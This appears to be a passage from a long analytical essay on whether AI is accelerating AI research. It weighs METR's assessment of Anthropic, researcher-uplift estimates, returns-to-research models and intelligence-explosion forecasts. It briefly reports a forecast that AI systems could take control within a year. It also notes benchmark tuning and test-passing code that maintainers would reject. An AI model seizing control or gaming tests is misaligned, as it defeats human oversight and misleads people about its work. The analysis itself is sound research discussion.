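Anthropic may also tune its models for its own benchmarks, which would inflate their scores. METR suggests two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's older models may have been more capable than their scores indicated, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor comparison.

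Revenue growth has also sped up, and revenue isn't a benchmark that models can be tuned to. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger share of the total, the total grew faster, even if neither company did. This is another reason to look at each company separately.

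### From a doubled pace to a tenfold researcher

If AI did double Anthropic's pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimates this larger factor in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the evidence that Anthropic removed.

She starts from the fact that AI improves through better algorithms and through larger training runs. Suppose that algorithms used to contribute a share a of progress, and that training runs keep growing at the old rate. To double the total, algorithmic progress has to go m times as fast, where

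a × m + (1 − a) = 2, so m = 1 + 1/a.

If a is between half and two-thirds, m is between 2.5 and 3, which matches Cotra's estimate. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Researchers also need experiments to find better algorithms, and those experiments run on chips that AI does not supply. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that progress is proportional to √(labour × compute), which is the formula for an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. If compute keeps to its old trend, speeding up progress by a factor of m takes m² times as much labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much.

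The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Under the steady-progress equation used earlier for chips, a technology can keep growing twice as fast only if research effort also grows twice as fast. Anthropic can't hire that quickly, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks the uplift might have reached about 10 after several months of faster progress, though she calls this very uncertain.

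The arithmetic is sound, but squaring m makes the answer very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table assumes that algorithms previously supplied 60% of progress and leaves out the last step.

| AI's effect on the overall pace | How much faster algorithms improve | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest of METR's alternative analyses) | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.7 | 2.8 |
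| 1.9 (METR's main estimate) | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 2.8 (top of the 95% interval) | 4 | 16 |

The uplift in each row is calculated as if AI caused the whole acceleration. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration in the main estimate, the uplift falls from 6.3 to a little under 5. It falls further if Anthropic's experiment compute grew faster than before, since the extra compute would then have caused part of the acceleration.

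The calculation also depends on σ, which measures how well thinking can replace experiments. If σ were 0.5, no amount of uplift could more than double algorithmic progress, so the overall pace could rise at most 1.6-fold. METR's main estimate would then be impossible without additional chips. So if that estimate and its attribution to AI are roughly right, experiments can't be that severe a bottleneck. This is useful evidence about σ, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine from the companies' spending.

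### Eight times as much code

Code output is another way to estimate the uplift. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, output per engineer stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It rose in 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work longer on their own. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

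In July 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to convert the eightfold increase in code into research value in a note titled *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, and that AI helps only with the code. If the value of their research is proportional to √(code × other work), eight times as much code multiplies that value by √8, or about 2.8.

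Kwa found that formulas other than the square root give nearly the same answer. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers quickly run out of uses for extra code and spend more time on other things. AI would then have to make coding about 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code. Coding would take 17% of their time, and the hours saved would still make them about 2.75 times as productive. If code is a very good substitute, they would spend 95% of their time on it. A speed-up of about four would then explain the eightfold increase, and they would be about 3.1 times as productive. The answers are close partly by luck, because the main correction for substitution is zero when code output has grown by a factor of e² (about 7.4), which is close to eight.

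Kwa was more worried about whether a line of code was still worth as much as before. In METR's 2025 trial with software developers, people wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they used AI. Correcting for this, and for AI helping less with important code, brought his estimate down to about 2. People also use AI to write things they would never have written by hand, such as a program that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project, and these may be worth little. Kwa's best guess was an uplift of about 2.5 from coding assistants alone, but he stressed that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

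By Cotra's method, an uplift of 2.8 would speed up Anthropic's overall progress only about 1.4 times. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, and gets a speedup of nearly 1.8 times from the same uplift. Greenblatt gives labour slightly more weight, but most of the difference comes from Cotra's separate allowance for training runs. So even when people agree on the uplift, their estimates of overall progress can differ, partly because they disagree about how research turns into progress.

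The code figures are also from the spring, months before METR's assessment ended in late October. Code output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times and then 8 times in the next two quarters. If output kept rising, the uplift in October was higher than Kwa's estimate, though the uplift would have had to rise a great deal to reach 10.

### Asking the researchers

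Cotra noticed that her figure of 10 is close to the figure of about 12 that some Anthropic staff report informally. This agreement is only weak support for her figure, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure whether AI sped up experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they meant to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

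That result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks now took the original group 18% less time with AI and the new group 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considered the figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the speedup. Between 30% and 50% of the developers had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, so the trial was losing the tasks on which AI helped most. One developer avoided any task that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier for people to refuse to take part.

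The only experiment of this kind stopped working well once AI became so useful that people didn't want to give it up. Later claims about uplift rely mostly on surveys. *wunan's Shortform* describes an early survey in which heavy users at Anthropic reported a median uplift of two and a mean above three. wunan suspects that these figures were inflated. By March 2026, the median in Anthropic's survey was four.

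Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold productivity gain by a comparison. Anthropic would have to value having its AI as much as having no AI but technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings, reading and thinking. The article considers this very unlikely. Many people who say "four times as productive" are probably thinking only of the tasks they gave to AI, and not the rest of their week.

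METR (2026) had similar doubts about a survey that Anthropic used in February 2026 to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. It criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but because of other evidence. The growth in self-reported uplift may still reflect a real increase, since a constant tendency to exaggerate would not explain a rise from 2 to 12. But these numbers come from different groups who answered different questions.

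### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, so it does not depend on anyone's opinion of their own productivity. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially.

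According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), AI time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Doubling every four months is faster, probably because that figure reflects more recent models. It confirms that progress has sped up, but not that AI's help with research was the reason, so it doesn't independently confirm METR's result at Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including time horizons, and links it to reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, before AI could do much of the research.

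Time-horizon estimates are also imprecise for the best models. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. A month later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low. The interval was so wide because METR had few very long tasks, and the best models could already do nearly all the others. For many of the long tasks, METR had also estimated rather than measured how long a person would take.

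The more serious limitation is the kind of task. Companies can use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but this is much harder for choosing a research direction. METR therefore asked models to design new tests of AI for its own staff to use. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of them useful. The models also judged philosophical arguments less well than people did. Even in programming, passing a test can overstate how useful the work is. According to a March summary in METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent models that had passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests.

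Real discoveries are a useful check on all these scores. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at public records in August and found that people were discovering security flaws much faster and mathematical results somewhat faster. Progress in mathematics is harder to measure objectively, however. METR found no dramatic acceleration in optimisations, such as faster algorithms, which are the discoveries most like AI research, though companies may be keeping their best optimisations secret.

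### What a doubled pace rules out

If Anthropic was already at a strict speed limit in early 2025, it could not have gone faster in 2026. Whether the acceleration came from AI, hiring or better training methods matters little for this question, because any of them would show that the old pace was not the maximum. METR's confidence about training compute also supports this argument, because someone who believes in a cap could otherwise reply that the cap rises with the size of training runs.

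By nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI and Anthropic both sped up about twofold and ended at similar rates of progress, with Anthropic's somewhat higher. OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 raised the pace of the whole frontier, so the frontier had not been at its maximum before then. Anthropic therefore wasn't just catching up with a limit that OpenAI had already reached. A limit could still exist at or above the present pace, but then the steady progress of earlier years is no evidence for it.

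The strict cap can hold only if tuning, noise or the units of the index account for nearly all of the measured acceleration, in 2024 as well as in 2025. That is possible, since the lowest of METR's alternative estimates, 1.1, is close to no change, but it is unlikely because most of the other measures also sped up. The evidence doesn't bear on whether chips have a maximum rate of improvement, because nobody has measured how AI has affected the pace of Moore's law.

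Yudkowsky's prediction that "the rate of progress ought to speed up" is harder to confirm, because confirmation depends on what caused the speed-up. The prediction has passed its first real test if METR's attribution is right, but that test has hardly begun if nostalgebraist is right. Others who reasoned about causes also expected a speed-up but were far off about its size. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had forecast an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

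### Assistants and faster minds

The researchers in the 2008 argument are faster at everything. Cotra describes a tenfold uplift the same way, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every calendar day. She points out that this is much better than having ten colleagues, since ten people get in each other's way, and she doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up however many people it hired.

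Her picture illustrates the size of the benefit, not how the work is done. In practice, people at Anthropic direct AI agents and review what they produce. In April 2026 the company wrote that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". By October, METR still thought that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life". AI may write the code in minutes, but a person whose brain is no faster than it was in 2008 still decides what is worth trying.

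In this respect Anthropic's researchers resemble Engelbart's team, Hanson's example of people whose better tools did not make them radically more productive. If AI caused even half of Anthropic's acceleration, the tools made a large difference here, probably because they do some of the thinking instead of only displaying and storing its results. That would count against Hanson's comparison, but it isn't quite the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

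Agents can also work in parallel, which is more like adding staff than making staff faster. Yudkowsky thought that adding staff would help much less than making them faster, because some discoveries have to wait for others. A hundred agents testing a hundred variations at once do not shorten a sequence of steps the way one agent does when it finishes a day's programming in an hour. The measurements do not separate these two effects.

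The feedback loop exists in a limited form. Anthropic gives new models to most of its employees before the public gets them, including some it never releases, so one model helps to build the next. But people are still part of every round. If AI speeds up only the engineering, choosing what to build takes up a growing share of the time, as Amdahl's law implies. The 2008 argument assumes that this choice speeds up too, but METR's tests of judgement suggest that it had barely begun to by November 2026.

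## How far "progress will speed up" supports "there will be an explosion"

The doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic supports the prediction that progress will speed up, but it is much weaker evidence that an explosion will follow.

Suppose AI software used to become three times as efficient every year, and last year, with AI's help, it became nine times as efficient. If AI only cleared a backlog of easy improvements, next year's gain will fall back to threefold. If AI's help grows just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding improvements, the gain will stay at ninefold. And if every improvement adds more to the research effort than the next improvement requires, the gain might be fiftyfold, and even larger the year after. The prediction that progress would speed up is correct in all three cases, but only the last is an explosion.

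A return to the old pace is more likely than it sounds. In the research equation applied earlier to chips, the long-run pace of progress depends on how quickly research effort grows, not on how large it is. If an AI made everyone ten times as productive and then never improved, progress would be much faster for a while. But the remaining work would also get harder sooner, and the pace would fall back towards its old rate. The laboratory would keep the extra progress it had made, so the effect would still be large, but it wouldn't be an explosion.

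### The reactor, with numbers

In Yudkowsky's comparison with Fermi's reactor, the outcome depends on a single number, k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. Suppose 100 neutrons enter a reactor from outside. If k is 0.5, they produce 50 more, which produce 25, and so on, for a total of 200. In general the total is 100/(1 − k), so a k of 0.9 gives 1,000 neutrons and a k of 0.99 gives 10,000. The reaction dies out in all three cases, even though feedback multiplies the original 100 neutrons a hundredfold when k is 0.99.

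If k is exactly one, the reaction continues at a constant level. At Fermi's 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,150 generations, and at a k of 2 it doubles in one. All of these reactions involve feedback, so the observation that AI helps to improve AI is compatible with progress that dies out, grows slowly or explodes.

Unlike a reactor's chain reaction, which dies out when its multiplication ratio is below one, a closed research loop with a returns ratio r below one keeps making progress, but by a smaller percentage each year.

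Under Yudkowsky's rule for the weak inside view, a forecaster can conclude that "things should speed up here" but not by how much. A feedback loop runs away only if r exceeds one, so the method can support that claim only if every plausible value of r is above one. This was a reasonable assumption for chips, where r was about 5 before corrections, but estimates for software are much closer to one.

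### Estimates for AI software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the best-known early estimate of r in 2025, in Forethought's paper on whether automating AI research would cause a software intelligence explosion. For several areas of software, they divided the rate at which efficiency had doubled by the rate at which research inputs had grown. Their range for r was 1 to 4, all of it at or above the threshold.

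Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this range with other estimates. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess in 2024. Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied computer vision in 2025, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied both vision and language models that year.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | – | 1 to 4 |
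| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The lower end of Eth and Davidson's range now looks too high, since all but one of the other ranges extend below 1. The exception is language models, the most relevant field, so the table still leans towards acceleration, though much less than the chip data do.

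*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also discusses some weaknesses that the estimates share. Existing estimates mostly measure how much less computing power it takes to *train* a system. But the number of AI researchers that fit on a fixed stock of chips depends on how much it takes to *run* one, and nobody knows whether the two have similar returns. Gains that depended on ever larger training runs make r look too high, but most estimates also ignore improvements made after the main stage of training, which makes r look too low.

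Researchers are hard to count too. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in a field. If many of the useful ideas came from neighbouring fields that grew at a different rate, their estimate of r could be too high or too low.

### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli's more basic objection is that the usual equation adds up all research effort as if it were interchangeable, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. He points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Few people believe this, and the same doubt applies to a million copies of a mediocre AI.

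Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much useful work AI does per unit of computing power on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do hold everything up. Write α for the share of tasks that AI can do and σ for how easily one task can replace another. Even with unlimited AI labour, a fixed group of people can raise their research output at most

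(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61. The maximum is then about 6 times if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do nine-tenths. The maximum is high, but it stops rising when α does.

If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips is spread across more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. The number of AI researchers doesn't grow, and a fixed workforce slows down as the problems get harder.

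Tadepalli estimates efficiency mainly from the falling cost of reaching a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions, combined with three estimates from training. Together, these suggest that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

He measures capability by METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He assumes that research work has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's task set, judged by how long people took to do them. On that assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs a person. After removing the part of the trend that came from bigger training runs, he gets returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

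Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37%, only the capability condition failed in 7%, and both failed in the remaining 7%. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the input ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

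The simulations are more useful for identifying which unknown matters most, which is the rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, but 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

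Tadepalli's capability figure is probably too favourable, because it comes from tasks with checkable answers, where AI does best. If AI's judgement improves more slowly than its time horizon, the share of research that still needs people will shrink more slowly than he calculates.

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power used for experiments and training, as he says. This matters a great deal because his central estimate of 1.07 is barely above the threshold of one. Suppose experiments supplied half of past research effort, and the computing power for them grew 3.3-fold a year, as fast as the world's stock of AI chips. Total effort would then have grown faster than staff numbers, and the estimated returns would fall to about 0.9. With the stock of chips fixed, the threshold would also rise from one to two, as in Whitfill and Wu's model. This calculation assumes a σ of 1 between thinking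 and experiments, which nobody has established. But it suggests that, on his own data, the case for an explosion depends on experiments not mattering very much.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The writer and futurist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength cites a model from the Elasticity Institute, the research group that produced *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

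That paper's calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which one extra point corresponds to about 15% more effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If r is one, getting that 15% from better algorithms takes about 15% more cumulative research. So the loop sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by at least 15%.

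The paper estimates how much each point had raised researchers' productivity by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 16 points higher. It assumes that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end, as a survey of Anthropic's staff suggested. Each point would then have raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4. The paper describes even this estimate as generous.

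By that calculation, the loop is too weak by a factor of less than two. Naam's factor of 5 to 10 requires total research effort to have risen only about 1.3 to 1.6 times over the same 16 points. That smaller rise is a defensible reading of the evidence from early 2026. A METR survey found that technical workers believed AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and the effect on research as a whole would be smaller.

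The threshold is just as uncertain. The calculation assumes that algorithms became three times as efficient each year, but the paper also lists an estimate of tenfold for the whole process of building a model. With that figure, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7%, below the observed 9%. One could object that research effort has also grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold again. Either way, the choice among published estimates can change the conclusion from "far too weak" to "strong enough".

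Naam published his essay on 27 September 2026, more than five weeks before METR's assessment. He wrote in one heading that we're not seeing signs of acceleration, which METR's doubling contradicts if it is real. But the doubling doesn't fully answer his argument about the loop. Suppose the uplift had reached ten instead of four over those 16 points. Each point would then have added about 15% to the work of researchers, but only about 7% to the total if thinking makes up half of research effort. The loop would still be too weak by a factor of about two.

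These are averages over the whole period, and the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly argues that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A loop that was too weak on average could therefore already be strong enough at the margin. Naam's estimate fairly describes where the loop stood, but it is a poor basis for confidence about where it will be in a year.

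Naam doesn't claim much confidence. He notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, says he may be doing the same, and calls for better data. He also expects AI to progress faster than almost any other technology has. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog after a long private debate with Naam, remained agnostic.

### How large and how long

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) is the broadest review of these questions. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and Eth and Davidson. Its main conclusion is that a software explosion is possible and consistent with the evidence, but that AI's contribution has not yet reached the level needed to start one.

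The review reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues also estimate the effect of full automation, based on OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day and an AI's use of around 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day. That would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a factor of ten of uncertainty in each direction, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ.

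This would be an enormous speed-up even if the loop were too weak to sustain itself. The need for experiments and the difficulty of dividing research among millions of workers would limit how much of it showed up as progress. But the speed-up means someone can doubt an explosion and still expect a very sudden change.

The review estimates that if r is above one, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. The calculation starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months for software efficiency and shortens each doubling to 76% of the last. It assumes that AI does all the research, that r keeps its past value, and that neither experiments nor anything else slows progress.

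It also depends on λ, the exponent for extra effort, which rarely gets much attention. Since r is λ/β but the acceleration depends on λ − β, two loops with the same r can speed up at very different rates. The review averages estimates from three fields and gets a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This is surprising, because researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work, and the review lists duplication among the things that slow progress. The table repeats the calculation with lower values of λ.

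| r | λ | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 (the review's figures) | 1.40 | 8.5 | 17 months |
| 1.39 | 1 | 12 | 23 months |
| 1.39 | 0.5 | 24 | 44 months |
| 1.07 (Tadepalli's central estimate) | 1 | 51 | 7.6 years |

All four rows are explosions by the usual test. But in the last row, software has to become more than a quadrillion times as efficient before progress is ten times as fast, and r would very likely fall below one long before that. So even if we could prove that r is above one today, we wouldn't know whether to expect a dramatic event or a mild acceleration that stops.

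In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time, or how long it takes to go once around the loop, rapidly approaches zero. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first multiplies AI's ability by two, the second by four, the third by eight, and so on. This is faster than exponential growth, but there are only eight generations in two years, and ability stays finite throughout.

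The equations whose solutions reach infinity mostly treat the loop as continuous, so they leave out the months that a training run takes. Companies can avoid some of that delay by improving models they have already trained, but Chan and colleagues find it unclear how far this can go.

### Cotra's extrapolation

The boldest forecast to come out of METR's assessment is in the subtitle of Cotra's post: "if acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She considers it a reasonable default that better AI will speed researchers up by more than the factor of ten she estimates for today. If they now do a year's work in roughly a month, the next models will let them do it in less time, and those models will arrive sooner.

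The qualification "if acceleration compounds" in Cotra's subtitle assumes what is in dispute, that each gain adds enough to the research to produce the next. Her other qualification is "naive", which Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, takes as an acknowledgement that the reasoning is oversimplified, although he agrees with her about the urgency. Her argument also depends on METR's judgement, which outsiders can't check, that AI caused most of the speed-up.

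The main reason for doubting that the acceleration will compound is Cotra's own point that the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. If research effort used to triple every year, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes, and algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast as before, effort has to grow by a factor of 3^2.5, or about 16, every year to keep this up. Hiring and new chips supply a factor of three, so AI has to supply the remaining factor of about 5.2. If labour and experiments matter equally, the uplift must grow by the square of that, or about 27-fold a year.

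Anthropic staff's estimates of their uplift rose from about 4 in March 2026 to about 12 by the autumn, a rate of roughly five- to ninefold a year. On these assumptions, that is too slow even to maintain the doubled pace. The figures are rough, and the answer changes a lot if research effort used to grow more slowly, so this is not a refutation. But it shows that AI progress can level off even while researchers' uplift is rising rapidly.

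### Who is confident, and why

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, comes closest to a confident yes. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They count an AI as a superhuman researcher if a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027.

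METR's result was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this happening by November 2026 at less than 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. In most of their simpler methods, they then extend a recent trend, such as improvement in "research taste" (skill at choosing what to try) or the share of tasks that AI does alone, and get dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

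Several of these methods assume no further acceleration. This makes their forecasts of a superhuman researcher more robust, because they don't depend on r, but it also means they aren't evidence for what would happen afterwards. One method, a simple model by Davidson, does go further and reaches superintelligence in about a year, but it assumes that a software explosion takes place. The claim in the post's title that the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 after all is stronger than most of the calculations support. Lifland and colleagues also say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about why their model had been wrong.

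Davidson (2026) is himself less confident. *Updates from METR report* separates how soon AI will automate research from whether progress will then keep accelerating. He thinks METR's result is strong evidence on the first question and moderate evidence on the second. More capable models have added far more research labour than he expected, but he is still unsure whether that labour can keep producing progress without more chips, because a doubling rules out only the most extreme bottlenecks. Experiments could still cap progress at several times today's pace.

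Davidson adds that if AI did not cause most of Anthropic's acceleration, then ordinary research must have produced more progress than it used to, unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up. This suggests that the returns to research are higher than people thought, so sceptics about AI's role should raise their estimate of that part of the loop. The argument is right but limited, because a new training method that worked once could also explain the acceleration, and would provide little evidence about the returns to later research. Davidson concludes that it "could still go either way".

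Others have changed their views a lot since the summer. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Until recently, he thought this was most of a decade away. He was impressed by how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer, and he expects the same in AI research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano, who argued for gradual progress against Yudkowsky in 2021, now thinks AI systems could take control within 6 to 12 months.

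It is harder to find anyone confident that there won't be an explosion. Ege Erdil, whose chess estimate is the lowest in the table of returns, doesn't expect full automation until around 2040. Yet in a conversation described in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave about a 20% chance of an explosion that leads to AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, put it above 50%. They agreed that the difference was not very large. Neither estimate is close to what a speed limit would imply, or to the certainty that lopsided support for an explosion would justify.

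### Does the lopsided support carry over?

Naam, Erdil, Davidson and Kokotajlo all accept that automating research would speed up AI progress, so that claim passes Armstrong and Collopy's test of agreement. They disagree about whether the feedback loop can sustain itself, and careful estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for that. Yudkowsky's second condition therefore holds for the speed-up but not for the explosion.

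The inference fails more clearly for size and duration, which depend not only on r but also on λ, the generation time and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Nobody has good measurements of any of these. The inference also leaves open which abilities would accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. In a model of this kind, the feedback loop needs only the narrow ability, so AI could improve explosively at optimisation, programming and mathematics while improving more slowly at tasks where results take time or are hard to judge.

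The claim that progress would be concentrated in one project needs yet another argument. Suppose two companies follow the same path four months apart, which is roughly how far openly available models trail the best closed ones, according to an estimate that Chan and colleagues cite. If software doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months, the leader is a little less than twice as efficient as its rival. Once both are moving ten times as fast, a four-month lead amounts to almost nine doublings, making the leader nearly 500 times as efficient. Acceleration can therefore turn a modest lead into a huge one, which is why both papers raise concerns about power imbalances between companies and between states.

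But the rival in this example also reaches every point four months later. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses those months to pull further ahead or to stop the rival, and the leader's ideas may reach the rival much sooner than that. If the loop soon ran into limits, the rival could catch up completely. No company has broken away so far, but a four-month lead would matter much more if progress sped up tenfold than if it only doubled.
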